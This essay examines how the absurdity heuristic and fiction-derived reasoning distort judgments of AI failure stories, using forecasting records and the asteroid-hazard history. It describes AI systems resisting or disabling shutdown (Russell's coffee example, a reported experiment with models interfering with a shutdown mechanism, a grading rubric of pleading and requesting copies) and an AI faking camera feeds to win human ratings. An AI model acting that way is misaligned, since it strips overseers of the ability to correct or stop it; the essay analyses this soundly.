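# The absurdity heuristic and fictional evidence in judging AI failure stories

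## Failure stories and two ways of misjudging them

A failure story is a step-by-step account of how an AI system, or a proposal for making one safe, could lead to harm. AI safety researchers write these stories to find weaknesses before anyone builds the system, and looser versions reach the public through articles, speeches and films. People who hear one usually have no record of similar events to help them judge how seriously to take it. They can make two opposite mistakes, either rejecting the story because it sounds strange or resembles science fiction, or taking a plot from science fiction and reasoning from it as though it had happened.

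Psychologists had studied the habits of mind behind both errors for decades before anyone applied their findings to catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made an early attempt in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He conceded that there was not yet any experimental literature on how people think about human extinction, so the chapter extrapolates from errors people make about such things as flood insurance and causes of death.

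### How safety researchers use failure stories

Much of this work follows the pattern of a two-player game. A builder proposes a way to train or supervise an AI system and argues that the result would be safe. A breaker then tries to describe a course of events in which everyone carries out the proposal as planned and the system still does harm. The first technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), on translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's, presents ARC's reasoning as such a dialogue. In practice, one researcher often plays both parts.

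Suppose the builder proposes an AI system that watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out whichever plan leads to the best-rated video. The breaker replies that the predictive model may come to represent the world better than the raters understand it. Some of the available plans will then involve gaining influence in ways no rater would notice and using it to tamper with the cameras. A faked scene can look better than any real one, so a search for the best-looking video will tend to select one of these plans.

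Someone must now decide whether this story is plausible enough to count against the proposal. Researchers usually test whether it contradicts anything known about the world or about machine learning by adding details, such as which security hole is involved, whose computers are affected, and exactly how the ratings steer the search. The details sometimes show that steps which looked fine in outline are incompatible. One story, told against a method called imitative generalization, supposed an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms. This was contradictory, because the computer running the simulation is itself part of the world it would have to simulate. A modified version, in which the AI reasons in concepts alien to people, passed the test. The original's strangeness was not a reason to reject it, since concrete stories about future technology tend to sound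 strange.

But detail can make a story feel more plausible while making it less probable. Yudkowsky recounts an experiment in which one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave higher figures, although the combination cannot be more likely than the break alone. A breaker who names a particular security hole is checking that at least one coherent path to failure exists, which is different from predicting that the failure will come through that hole.

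In worst-case research, any coherent failure story is enough to make the builder revise the proposal, however improbable the story is. Elsewhere the builder may answer that the story is unlikely, state the assumption that rules it out, and perhaps test that assumption. Critics of the worst-case method worry that a long run of speculative counterexamples drives researchers away from ordinary techniques that would have worked. Outsiders can also mistake a counterexample for a prediction. "This training method does not rule out an AI that tampers with its own reward" is a much weaker claim than "AIs will tamper with their rewards". Someone who hears the stronger claim believes or ridicules something the breaker never asserted.

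### One story in two wordings

In one AI failure story, a system resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a version that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in a debate with Yann LeCun and other AI researchers. Russell describes a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to collect reward. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A "human" in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off. The agent has a button that switches off the human, and the optimal policy is to press it.

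The story can be restated as a mechanism, meaning its causal steps without plot or characters. Let the coffee be worth 1 and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the agent off before it has the coffee. Leaving the human alone earns 1 − *p* on average, while pressing the button earns 1, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. As Russell points out, this calculation doesn't involve hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. It does rest on assumptions that a sceptic can dispute: pressing the button carries no penalty (with a penalty of *c*, the agent would press only when *p* exceeded *c*), the agent's model of the world includes the off-switch, and its designers gave it no reason to leave people alone.

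In a film version of the same story, a laboratory's computer realises one night that it is alive. It overhears the engineers planning to switch it off in the morning. It does not want to die, so it seals the doors, lies to the one engineer who still trusts it, and attacks the others with the building's machinery until that engineer reaches the power cable.

In both versions a machine resists being switched off, but the reasons differ, so the predictions do too. If the machine resists only because shutdown would keep it from fetching the coffee, it should stop resisting once the coffee is on the table. A machine that wants to survive would resist just as hard after the task as before it.

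Even people who are trying to describe the mechanism find it difficult to keep film imagery out. An article in Scientific American derives self-preservation as a logical consequence of the coffee task, but calls it a "wish" and soon describes a robot exterminating anyone who might interfere. Russell's own lecture slides present the argument as the robot's own thought, that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, and then add a Taser. This shorthand is memorable and fairly harmless, but it turns a point about expected reward into a character's speech.

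Researchers can avoid choosing between the wordings by measuring the behaviour. The grading instructions in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) define shutdown resistance in a language model by what the model writes: pleading, stalling, bargaining, playing on the user's guilt, or asking for backups or copies of itself. Sentimental remarks alone do not count, but a real attempt to prevent the shutdown counts even if it is polite. Several of these behaviours could appear in a film script. But even if a model showed all of them, that would not establish whether the cause was an unfinished task, imitation of stories about machines, or something else.

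### The mental shortcuts behind both errors

The two errors build on shortcuts that *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes as generally useful but prone to severe and systematic mistakes.

Representativeness means judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. When people are told that Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail, they judge how likely he is to be a librarian by how well he fits the stereotype. They overlook that farmers far outnumber librarians, which should strongly affect their estimate.

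Availability means judging how likely or frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. When Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of well-known men and women, listeners wrongly thought that the sex with the more famous names was also more numerous. People also guess that more English words begin with *r* than have *r* as their third letter, when the reverse is true. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a successful 2016 replication of the letter result with about 2,900 participants, although psychologists have disputed whether ease of recall explains it. The examples that come to mind need not come from experience. Yudkowsky cites a study in which people's errors about common causes of death correlated strongly with selective reporting in two newspapers (.85 and .89).

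The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim improbable because it is unlike what one is used to. Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) describes it as a likely mirror image of representativeness. Steve seems to be a librarian because he resembles one, and a computer that disables its operator seems impossible because it resembles no computer the listener has known. The habit is often sound. Absurdity bias is the error of letting it override better evidence or using it where it does not work.

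Fictional evidence consists of invented events that someone uses as if they were observations about the real world, even without believing that they happened. According to Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, people who bring up *The Terminator* in discussions of AI know that it is a film, yet they ask whether clever machines "didn't" lead to nuclear war, as they might ask about a historical precedent. The film comes to mind as a remembered case would.

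The 2006 chapter adds a second factor, anchoring, which is the pull of a starting point on later estimates even when people know that the starting point is meaningless. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked subjects what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it had stopped at 65. Yudkowsky reasons that if a random number can shift estimates this way, a whole film should shift them more. The inference is plausible, but the wheel experiment did not test it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related bias, good-story bias, which is the tendency to overrate scenarios that would make a good story and underrate dull ones.

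Suppose two people hear the shutdown story, and both have seen *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. One can picture the story at once, finds it familiar, and judges it likely. The other pictures the same scenes, remembers that they come from a film, and concludes that the story is "only fiction". The resemblance to the film has moved their judgments in opposite directions, and neither has yet considered whether an agent with a task would gain anything by disabling its switch.

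This is why we can't predict from the resemblance alone which way a judgment will err. Tversky and Kahneman made a similar point about risky expeditions: vivid descriptions of what might go wrong can make an expedition appear exceedingly dangerous, whatever the real odds, while dangers that are hard to conceive of are left out of the estimate. The film can distort a sceptic's judgment as easily as an alarmist's. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* contrasts HAL's fear of death with real systems. That contrast rebuts only the film's version of the worry, so the essay also takes up the argument that self-preservation helps with almost any goal.

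### Biased, wrong, or starting from somewhere else

How much a resemblance to film should count depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. One's new odds should be the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, an urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of them one colour and one-third the other. Someone draws five balls, four red and one white. A red ball is twice as likely to come from a mostly red urn as from a mostly white one, and a white ball is half as likely. The five draws together are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½, or 8, times as likely if the urn is mostly red. A person who began with even odds should now hold odds of 8 to 1 that it is mostly red.

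The same reasoning applies to failure stories. To use invented figures, if 60 percent of unsound stories resembled some film and only 30 percent of sound ones did, the resemblance would have a likelihood ratio of one half, so noticing it should halve the odds that a story is sound. If the two percentages were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the resemblance should not change the odds.

A judgment is biased when something influences it that should not, or influences it more than the evidence warrants. It is wrong when it doesn't match the facts. Often a judgment is only one of the two. Lord Kelvin was badly wrong when he argued that the Earth could not have existed for even forty million years, but he relied on several independent calculations and wasn't simply rejecting a strange idea. A person who laughs off a failure story because it reminds them of *The Terminator* is biased, but may be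 right by luck if the story contains a contradiction they never looked for. When Leo Szilard proposed that a fission chain reaction could power nuclear weapons, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi was wrong, but we can't tell from the outcome whether he was biased. We would have to know what evidence he had and how he weighed it.

Yudkowsky, who tells both stories, warns against diagnosing bias too eagerly. Any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will match the pattern of some psychological error, so critics should first find the factual mistake: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" The advice applies equally to people who warn of AI catastrophe and people who doubt it.

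People with different prior beliefs can also disagree without bias on either side. Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a personality sketch came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the numbers were reversed. For any sketch, the odds that it described an engineer should have been 5.44 times higher for the subjects who were told there were 70 engineers, but the two sets of subjects mistakenly gave essentially the same answers.

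Suppose two reviewers of the shutdown story agree that a new experiment favours it by a likelihood ratio of 8. If one began with odds of 1 to 100, that reviewer ends at 8 to 100, a probability of about 7 percent. If the other began at 1 to 4, that reviewer ends at 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Both have handled the experiment correctly, and they still disagree only because they started from different odds. Calling those starting odds a prior does not make them unbiased, because they can come from films or from a feeling that the whole subject is silly.

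Sometimes people agree on the observation but dispute the ratio itself. A reader of Human Progress's newsletter brought up an experiment in which some AI models interfered with a shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions not to. The reply was that this looked like sophisticated role-play, since the same models comply in other settings, depending on wording and framing, and a stable drive for self-preservation would not produce that pattern. The two sides disagree about how probable the interference would be if the models had no such drive. Experimenters can investigate that by changing the wording of the instructions while keeping the task the same.

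## When a sense of absurdity is good evidence and when it misleads

How strange a claim sounds is evidence about whether it is true, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often false claims sound strange than true ones. In everyday life the difference is large. Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of the false claims a person hears in a month sound absurd and only 2 percent of the true ones do. The likelihood ratio for an absurd-sounding claim being true is then 0.02 to 0.5, or 1 to 25. Someone who would otherwise have given an everyday claim odds of 1 to 4 (20 percent) should lower them to 1 to 100 (about 1 percent) if it sounds absurd, and can reasonably dismiss it without investigating.

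Absurdity is weaker evidence against claims about technology fifty years ahead, because much of what happens over such a span would have sounded absurd at the start. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90 percent of the false claims and 60 percent of the true ones sound absurd. The ratio of true to false is now 2 to 3, so the same person should move only from 20 percent to about 14 percent. Anyone who drops to 1 percent has applied the everyday ratio to a claim about the distant future, which is a form of absurdity bias.

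### How the heuristic becomes a bias

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky treats the absurdity heuristic as representativeness in reverse. His examples of what triggers it include eggs unscrambling themselves, water flowing upward, machines thinking and dead people coming back to life. These all feel absurd in much the same way, but the obstacles to them are very different. An egg is overwhelmingly unlikely to unscramble itself, while no known law of physics forbids a machine from thinking. Yudkowsky describes three circumstances in which relying on the feeling of absurdity becomes a bias.

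A sense of absurdity can mislead when people know the underlying laws and could calculate the answer. Nearly everything falls when released, so an object that falls upward sounds absurd. But a party balloon of 14 litres displaces about 17 grams of air, while the helium inside weighs a little over 2 grams and the rubber perhaps 3, which leaves a net lift of about 12 grams. Anyone who can do this calculation doesn't need the rule that things fall. Yudkowsky adds that people may still find it hard to trust the calculation until they see the balloon rise.

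Yudkowsky's historical example is Lee de Forest, an American radio inventor whom federal prosecutors tried for fraud in 1913. Yudkowsky quotes an accusation that de Forest had sold stock by making "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" that the human voice would cross the Atlantic by radio within a few years. In 1915, AT&T engineers transmitted speech by radio from Virginia to Paris, using improved versions of an amplifying tube that de Forest had invented.

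The trial is a more complicated example than the quotation suggests. The Atlanta Constitution's *Lee De Forest Under Arrest* (1912) reported that police had arrested de Forest on a charge that he and his associates used the mails to sell stock fraudulently. According to The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913), the prosecutor's opening speech was about money throughout. The prosecutor said the company had let investors believe that business was flourishing after the Navy found its radio telephones useless, and had paid 12 percent dividends out of the proceeds of selling more stock. The jury acquitted de Forest and convicted three of his associates. So the accusers were wrong about what radio could do, but they had good grounds for suspecting the people selling it.

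Yudkowsky suspects that people react more strongly to an absurdity when it would ruin a plan or point to a swindle. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street is only odd. If he says the little blue man will bring you a pot of gold once you hand over your wallet, the absurdity becomes a reason to keep your wallet. Distrusting the offer is sensible, but people can easily extend that distrust to the technical claim behind an offer, and in de Forest's case that claim was sound.

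The reaction can also override data that come without any explanation. Yudkowsky's example is a person who can't accept studies showing that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, because everyone knows that medicine cures people. The example works only if the person doesn't object to the studies. Someone who thinks they were too small or measured the wrong outcomes is disputing the evidence, which is different from finding the conclusion absurd. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that people mishandle abstract information for many reasons, and he uses the term "absurdity bias" only when the sense of absurdity is the cause.

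Lastly, the heuristic fails when the visible features of the world change so fast that resemblance to the present is poor evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this is normal over periods of about fifty years. The regularities that survive are deeper ones, such as physical laws. As far as he knows, none of the twentieth-century events that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth century violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. One commenter objected that nuclear reactions do violate the law as physicists understood it in 1850, and that it survives because Einstein taught them to count mass as energy. The objection doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's advice, but it shows that even a well-established law can need restating. Another commenter thought he had passed over the harder question of which features of the world stay stable, and for how long. Over fifty years, for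 example, telephones changed far more than their uses did.

### Has crying "absurd" done worse than guessing?

Yudkowsky then makes the much bolder claim that the absurdity heuristic has done worse than "maximum entropy" over the last few centuries, meaning that people would have predicted better by spreading their belief evenly over the possibilities. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving each answer a 50% probability.

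A commenter replied that this holds for things that looked absurd a hundred years ago and then happened, but that those things are "a highly self-selected sample". People remember the inventions that experts scoffed at and that later worked, but not the far larger number of scoffed-at schemes that came to nothing. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the famous surprises show only that true claims often sound absurd (the 60 percent in the invented example). We can't tell from them how often false claims sound absurd, or how many absurd-sounding claims are true.

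Memory also misleads in the other direction. In a follow-up post, *Why is the Future So Absurd?* (2007), Yudkowsky attributes this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. People see history as a series of steps towards a normal present, so they forget how strange most of those steps would have sounded beforehand. Someone who forgets this will put the 60 percent too low and trust the heuristic too much.

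The commenter who had objected to the selected sample later added that "absurd" has two meanings. It can mean that a claim seems implausible on the surface, which may be a modest reason to doubt it. It can also mean that the claim has less than a one in a hundred, or one in a thousand, chance of being true. The commenter strongly doubted that surface implausibility is worthless as evidence, but agreed that it could never by itself justify such a low probability for a prediction about the distant future.

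How costly the verdict is can be worked out with the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading probability forecasts. The forecaster's score on each claim is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero and all others are negative. Someone who always says 50 percent scores −0.69 every time. Someone who gives every absurd-sounding claim 1 percent scores −0.01 when the claim proves false and −4.61 when it proves true. If *r* is the share of such claims that come true, the two forecasters do equally well when

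−4.61 × *r* − 0.01 × (1 − *r*) = −0.69,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.15. The scoffer does worse than the coin only if more than about 15 percent of absurd-sounding claims come true. For more extreme scoffers the threshold is lower.

| Probability given to every absurd-sounding claim | Share that must come true before a coin flip scores better |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 27 percent |
| 1 percent | 15 percent |
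| 1 in 1,000 | 10 percent |
| 1 in a million | 5 percent |

If "absurd" means strictly impossible, then calling even one true claim absurd earns an infinitely bad score, and Yudkowsky is right by definition. He does write that people ruled out what actually happened, which fits this strict meaning. But few people who call an idea absurd would bet against it at infinite odds.

One commenter defended Yudkowsky with a similar calculation. If someone gives ten claims a 1 percent chance each and one comes true, they gave the true claim a tenth of the probability that a 10 percent forecast would have. That loss far outweighs the gain from giving the nine false claims a lower probability. This is correct, since a forecaster who said 10 percent throughout would have given the whole set of results about four times as much probability. But the scoffer who said 1 percent would still have given it about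 nine times as much as someone who flipped a coin, or said 50 percent, for each claim. The calculation shows that 1 percent was overconfident, which is a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's.

A coin flip is also rather easy to beat. If a claim describes one of ten equally plausible outcomes, a person who knows nothing else should give it 10 percent, and the scoffer does worse than that person once about 4 percent of such claims come true. So Yudkowsky's claim depends on how the question divides up the possible outcomes, as well as on how often strange things happen.

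### What became of old forecasts

Studies of old forecasts come close to supplying the missing rate, although they count predictions in general, not just those that seemed absurd. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) reports that fewer than half of the predictions it examined, made by Americans in those years, had come true or were on the way to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. If resemblance to the present were strong evidence, the forecasts of no change should have done much better. The result may partly reflect which forecasts get written down, since few people record predictions that ordinary things will stay the same. Wise also found that technical expertise helped little, so an expert's sense of what is absurd may deserve less deference than it usually gets.

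In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list. They judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). Pervasive business use of computers was among the best-rated items, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, so a single accuracy rate for all technology may hide large differences between fields.

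Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these forecasts. If they meant that each item had at least a 90 percent chance, the logarithmic score penalizes them as heavily as it does any scoffer. A forecaster who gives every claim 90 percent scores worse than one who gives every claim 50 percent, unless at least 73 percent come true. Muehlhauser thinks they probably were that overconfident, but warns that many items were vague and that nobody at the time polled other experts on which items seemed surprising. Kahn and Wiener also listed ten "radical possibilities" that they did not expect by 2000, or perhaps ever. A long list of such possibilities, written before anyone knew the outcomes, would test the heuristic much better than a list of things the forecasters expected.

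Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, looked for forecasters who had not become famous for being right. He commissioned Arb Research to collect and score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, mostly about events at least thirty years ahead. His *The track record of futurists seems fine* reports that Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35 percent. Arb also rated how surprising each prediction would have been when it was made, from already well known to prescient. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and far from obvious. He was much less impressed by Heinlein, because some of Heinlein's correct predictions were that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen.

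Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found far lower accuracy rates: 7 percent for Ray Kurzweil, 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 percent for Patrick Dixon. Differences in grading explain some of the gap. Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86 percent of the time, but Luu got 7 percent from the same list of predictions that an admirer had cited to support that figure. Luu also gave a perfect score to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly makes conservative predictions and bets against other people's rash ones. In bets like Caplan's, the sense that an idea is far-fetched has been quite good evidence against it.

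These rates lie on both sides of the 15 percent threshold. On Kurzweil's predictions, as Luu grades them, someone who gave each one a 1 percent chance would have scored comfortably better than a coin flip, while someone who gave each a one-in-a-million chance would have scored worse. On Asimov's, both would have scored much worse than the coin flip. The studies don't establish that the absurdity heuristic has done worse than guessing, because none of them sampled claims by how absurd they sounded. But they are strong evidence against treating "absurd" as "certainly false" when the claim is about technology decades away, and about as strong against the kind of confidence Kahn and Wiener had.

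### Every argument stops somewhere

A person still has to decide when to stop checking. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took up this problem in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022) after a reader complained about an earlier post. That post made fun of Neom, a Saudi development whose plans included a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. Alexander's main argument was that such a building is absurd. The reader asked whether this was the same bias he warned others about, since he took the risk of AI catastrophe seriously and many people find that absurd too.

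Alexander replied that every argument, followed far enough, ends in an appeal to absurdity. Suppose he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. He would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check that against the cost of other Saudi projects, but he would then be assuming that no Saudi conspiracy is hiding a revolutionary building technology. Any argument against the conspiracy would also rest on unargued premises. People have to leave some assumptions unquestioned to finish an argument, although it is closed-minded to question none.

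He thinks a writer can stop at the first point that readers accept. His readers already thought Neom was a bad idea, so he could simply point at it. He doesn't extend this to writers who claim to be settling a live dispute. As a young man he read a book of dubious studies supporting extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals, but found only people laughing at the idea. Even where readers agree with him, he worries that they will count his mockery as further evidence when it only repeats their own first impression.

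This rule doesn't help someone who is thinking alone. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's three cases don't help either, because they cover situations where somebody has already supplied the facts that contradict the intuition. A person who dismisses evolution because monkeys obviously can't turn into people made an earlier mistake by never looking for those facts. Alexander offers four partial remedies, which he calls parts of a "mediocre answer".

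He suggests keeping score of one's predictions. If things a person gives a 1 percent chance happen a third of the time, that person stops investigating too soon and, by the calculation above, would have done better with a coin. This works for elections and product launches, but the results of fifty-year forecasts arrive too late to correct anyone's habits. People can also look at the evidence again when someone they trust urges them to, and occasionally check thoroughly something they feel sure of. If enough people make such checks, someone will find the mistaken dismissals.

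The last remedy is to ask why a claim has come up. Nobody needs to consider at length whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nothing singled that number out. Neom deserves consideration because a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it, so anyone who calls it absurd should be able to explain the government's behaviour. Alexander explains it by saying that the king is a megalomaniac and that people are afraid to voice dissent. He says he dislikes this kind of argument because it explains why people hold a belief instead of showing that the belief is false. His dislike seems justified, because one can find a plausible motive for almost any claim, including true ones.

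### Asteroids and perpetual motion

The danger of asteroid impacts was one such claim. The astronomer Clark Chapman, who helped bring it to public attention, tells the story in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998). A Harvard astronomer wrote about a large asteroid hitting the Earth as early as 1941, and by 1990 scientists had robust statistics that differed little from estimates made decades earlier. An object more than a kilometre wide strikes about once in 100,000 years, or one chance in a thousand per century, and a slightly larger one could threaten civilisation. Multiplying the probability by the death toll gives an average of hundreds of deaths a year, comparable to some familiar natural hazards.

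Chapman and others nevertheless ran into what astronomers called the "giggle factor". When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about impacts in a speech, columnists and humorists mocked him. A conference on mass extinctions at first rejected a paper by Chapman and a colleague on the present-day hazard, then gave them space for a poster. After Congress asked NASA to study the problem, the agency sent back brief reports, printed as few copies as it could and issued no press releases. Chapman attributes this at least partly to the giggle factor.

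Critics also had the kind of explanation that Alexander's last remedy calls for. Edward Teller and other veterans of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, were promoting weapons against asteroids just as the Cold War ended and their original purpose disappeared. Some astronomers wanted money for telescopes. Chapman himself thought part of the weapons work was mistaken because it targeted small objects that burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere, and he asked for his name to be removed from one report. The hazard was real, even though the suspicions about motive were reasonable and some of the proposals were far-fetched.

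Attitudes changed after July 1994, when the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth. NASA set up its programme for finding near-Earth objects in the wake of the collision, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. Yet the collision added little to what scientists knew about the risk on Earth, since Jupiter, as Chapman notes, is hit at least a thousand times more often. It gave people an example they could picture, so availability probably did much to persuade them, when the statistics should have done so earlier. As with Yudkowsky's balloon, people found the hazard believable once they had seen something happen.

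Even then, the laughter faded slowly. In 2000, the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that American astronomers were still struggling with the giggle factor. It also reported that NASA was years behind on a promise to find all the dangerous objects, largely because it spent only $2 million a year on the search. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, by Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, recounts that NASA took on the task of defending the planet from impacts in 2016, after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid's small moon, and changed its orbit, according to IPM's *Defending Earth* (2023).

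Asteroids make a good story of vindication, which is also a reason not to generalise from them. One of Yudkowsky's commenters quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan: people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Perpetual motion machines are an example of an idea that sounds absurd and is wrong. A typical design is a wheel with weights on hinged arms that swing outward on one side, where the extra leverage is meant to keep the wheel turning. The weights on that side do have more leverage, but at any moment there are fewer of them, and the two effects cancel. More generally, a wheel that returned to its starting position after doing useful work, without fuel or an outside push, would have created energy from nothing.

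In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, so the academicians relied on mechanics and a long record of failures. That record was a much better guide than a first impression, and the law later confirmed their judgment. An examiner today who dismisses a new design without finding its particular flaw may look like a columnist who ignores the calculations and laughs at the threat from asteroids, but the examiner has a well-tested law to appeal to.

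People who judge AI failure stories seldom have anything as decisive as crater counts or the conservation of energy. The coffee-fetching model shows when an agent would gain by disabling its off-switch, but we can't use physics to determine whether real systems will meet those conditions. People's judgments can therefore depend heavily on first impressions, such as that a story is science fiction.

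## Rejecting a story because it resembles science fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, said that talk of superhuman AI sets off an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction (Fortune, 2025). As an argument, the reaction is that this story resembles a film, things that resemble films don't happen, and so this won't happen. The middle step, which people seldom state, is false, since films showed moon landings and video calls decades before either was possible. The weaker claim that resembling a film makes a story less likely to come true could still be right.

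### How much a resemblance shows

In the invented example used earlier, unsound stories resembled films twice as often as sound ones, so a resemblance halved the odds that a story was sound. The real percentages are probably much closer together, because films have already depicted most kinds of AI failure. An army of hostile machines hunts people down in *The Terminator*. HAL resists being disconnected in *2001*, and an android in *Ex Machina* manipulates a visitor into helping it escape. A story can therefore resemble a film whether it comes from a careful researcher describing an AI that resists shutdown or talks its way out of confinement, or from a crank predicting that killer androids will arrive within months.

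Suppose 90 percent of sound stories and 95 percent of unsound ones resemble some film. The likelihood ratio is then 90 to 95, so someone who gave a story a 20 percent chance of being sound should lower that to about 19 percent after noticing the resemblance. If many unsound stories are too muddled to film, the resemblance could instead count slightly in a story's favour. If only 85 percent of unsound stories resembled a film, for example, the same person should raise the estimate to about 21 percent. Nobody has measured these percentages, but unless they are far apart, the resemblance should hardly change anyone's estimate.

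A closer resemblance to science fiction can be more informative. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, and a failure story with that detail would deserve rejection. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, remarks that a person generates only as much electricity as a potato and costs far more to farm. More basically, people give off no more energy than they take in as food, so the machines would do better to burn the food. That objection would be just as good if nobody had made the film, so once a critic has found the faulty detail, the resemblance adds nothing to the case against the story.

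### When the details came from a film

A better objection is that the story came from fiction. Suppose a friend says that an AI will seize a country's missiles and start a nuclear war, and every detail comes from *The Terminator*. The friend would have told the same story whether or not such a war was likely, so the fact that they told it is not evidence for such a war.

The friend's telling has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a listener who gave the claim a 5 percent chance beforehand should still give it 5 percent. A listener who raised that estimate to 20 percent because the friend seemed well informed should return to 5 percent.

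But the listener has no reason to lower the estimate to 1 percent. Learning that a clock has stopped is a reason to ignore it, not to conclude that the time it shows is wrong. The friend's detailed version was always less likely than the bare claim that an AI could cause a disaster, but the prior should already account for that, so finding out about the film is no reason to lower the probability again.

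The one exception is when an expert who would have offered a sound argument if there were one uses a film plot instead, which is a bad sign for the story. Suppose such experts use film plots 20 percent of the time when a sound argument exists and 40 percent of the time when none does. The likelihood ratio is then one half, which lowers a probability of 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. This inference works only for someone who would know the better argument, and it no longer holds once anyone supplies one.

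Origin also matters much less when listeners can check the reasoning. The calculation in the coffee example is correct even if Russell got the idea from *2001*. A sceptic who traces the idea to HAL still has to say which of the calculation's assumptions fails in real systems.

### Critics who answer the film

Eden complains that critics often skip this work and attack the plots of films instead. His think tank, the Sapience Project, became interested in the question through conference sessions in 2009 and 2010 and a 2013 book in which each essay on a "technological singularity" came with a short rebuttal by a critic. He found that nearly all the careful accounts rejected the robot uprising, yet critics kept refuting it. Some even attributed film plots to writers who had carefully disowned them. He cites articles in the Guardian and Ars Technica as examples.

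According to Eden, the danger in the careful accounts is indifference, not malevolence. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because anyone wants to enslave pigs. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to. He also repeats Bostrom's example of a superintelligent system whose top goal is making paperclips. It converts the Earth into paperclip factories because its programmers left out any concern for people.

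Eden is right that refuting *The Terminator* does not refute the paperclip story. But the paperclip story, which replaces malevolence with indifference, needs evidence of its own. The sea mink shows that an indifferent species can destroy another, but not that AI systems will be indifferent or powerful enough for their indifference to matter. Eden also notes that philosophers and scientists used films to explain their own ideas, so critics did not invent the connection, and he himself recommends *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* as a better guide than *The Terminator*. His argument that machines won't spontaneously develop human traits leaves out systems that learn from human writing, some of it fiction.

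Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts objections to AI risk into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. "Anti-Media Bias", one of six entries under bias, is the closest to the science-fiction objection. The objection also appears in his long list of insults, which includes "Terminator-like fantasies", "technopanic" and "Frankenstein complex". He uses a separate label, "Skeptics of Strawman", for people who have met only weak arguments for AI risk and reasonably found them weak. Someone who knows the subject only from films belongs in that group.

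The classification usefully separates the appeal to genre from thirteen technical objections, such as that an AI has no body and so can't hurt anyone, or that people can always turn it off. Critics can defend those objections with evidence. Yampolskiy uses the word "bias" less carefully. He also applies it to the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried, which would be ordinary evidence if it were true. And he defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, while conceding that the evidence is weaker for superintelligent systems, which don't exist and so can't be tested.

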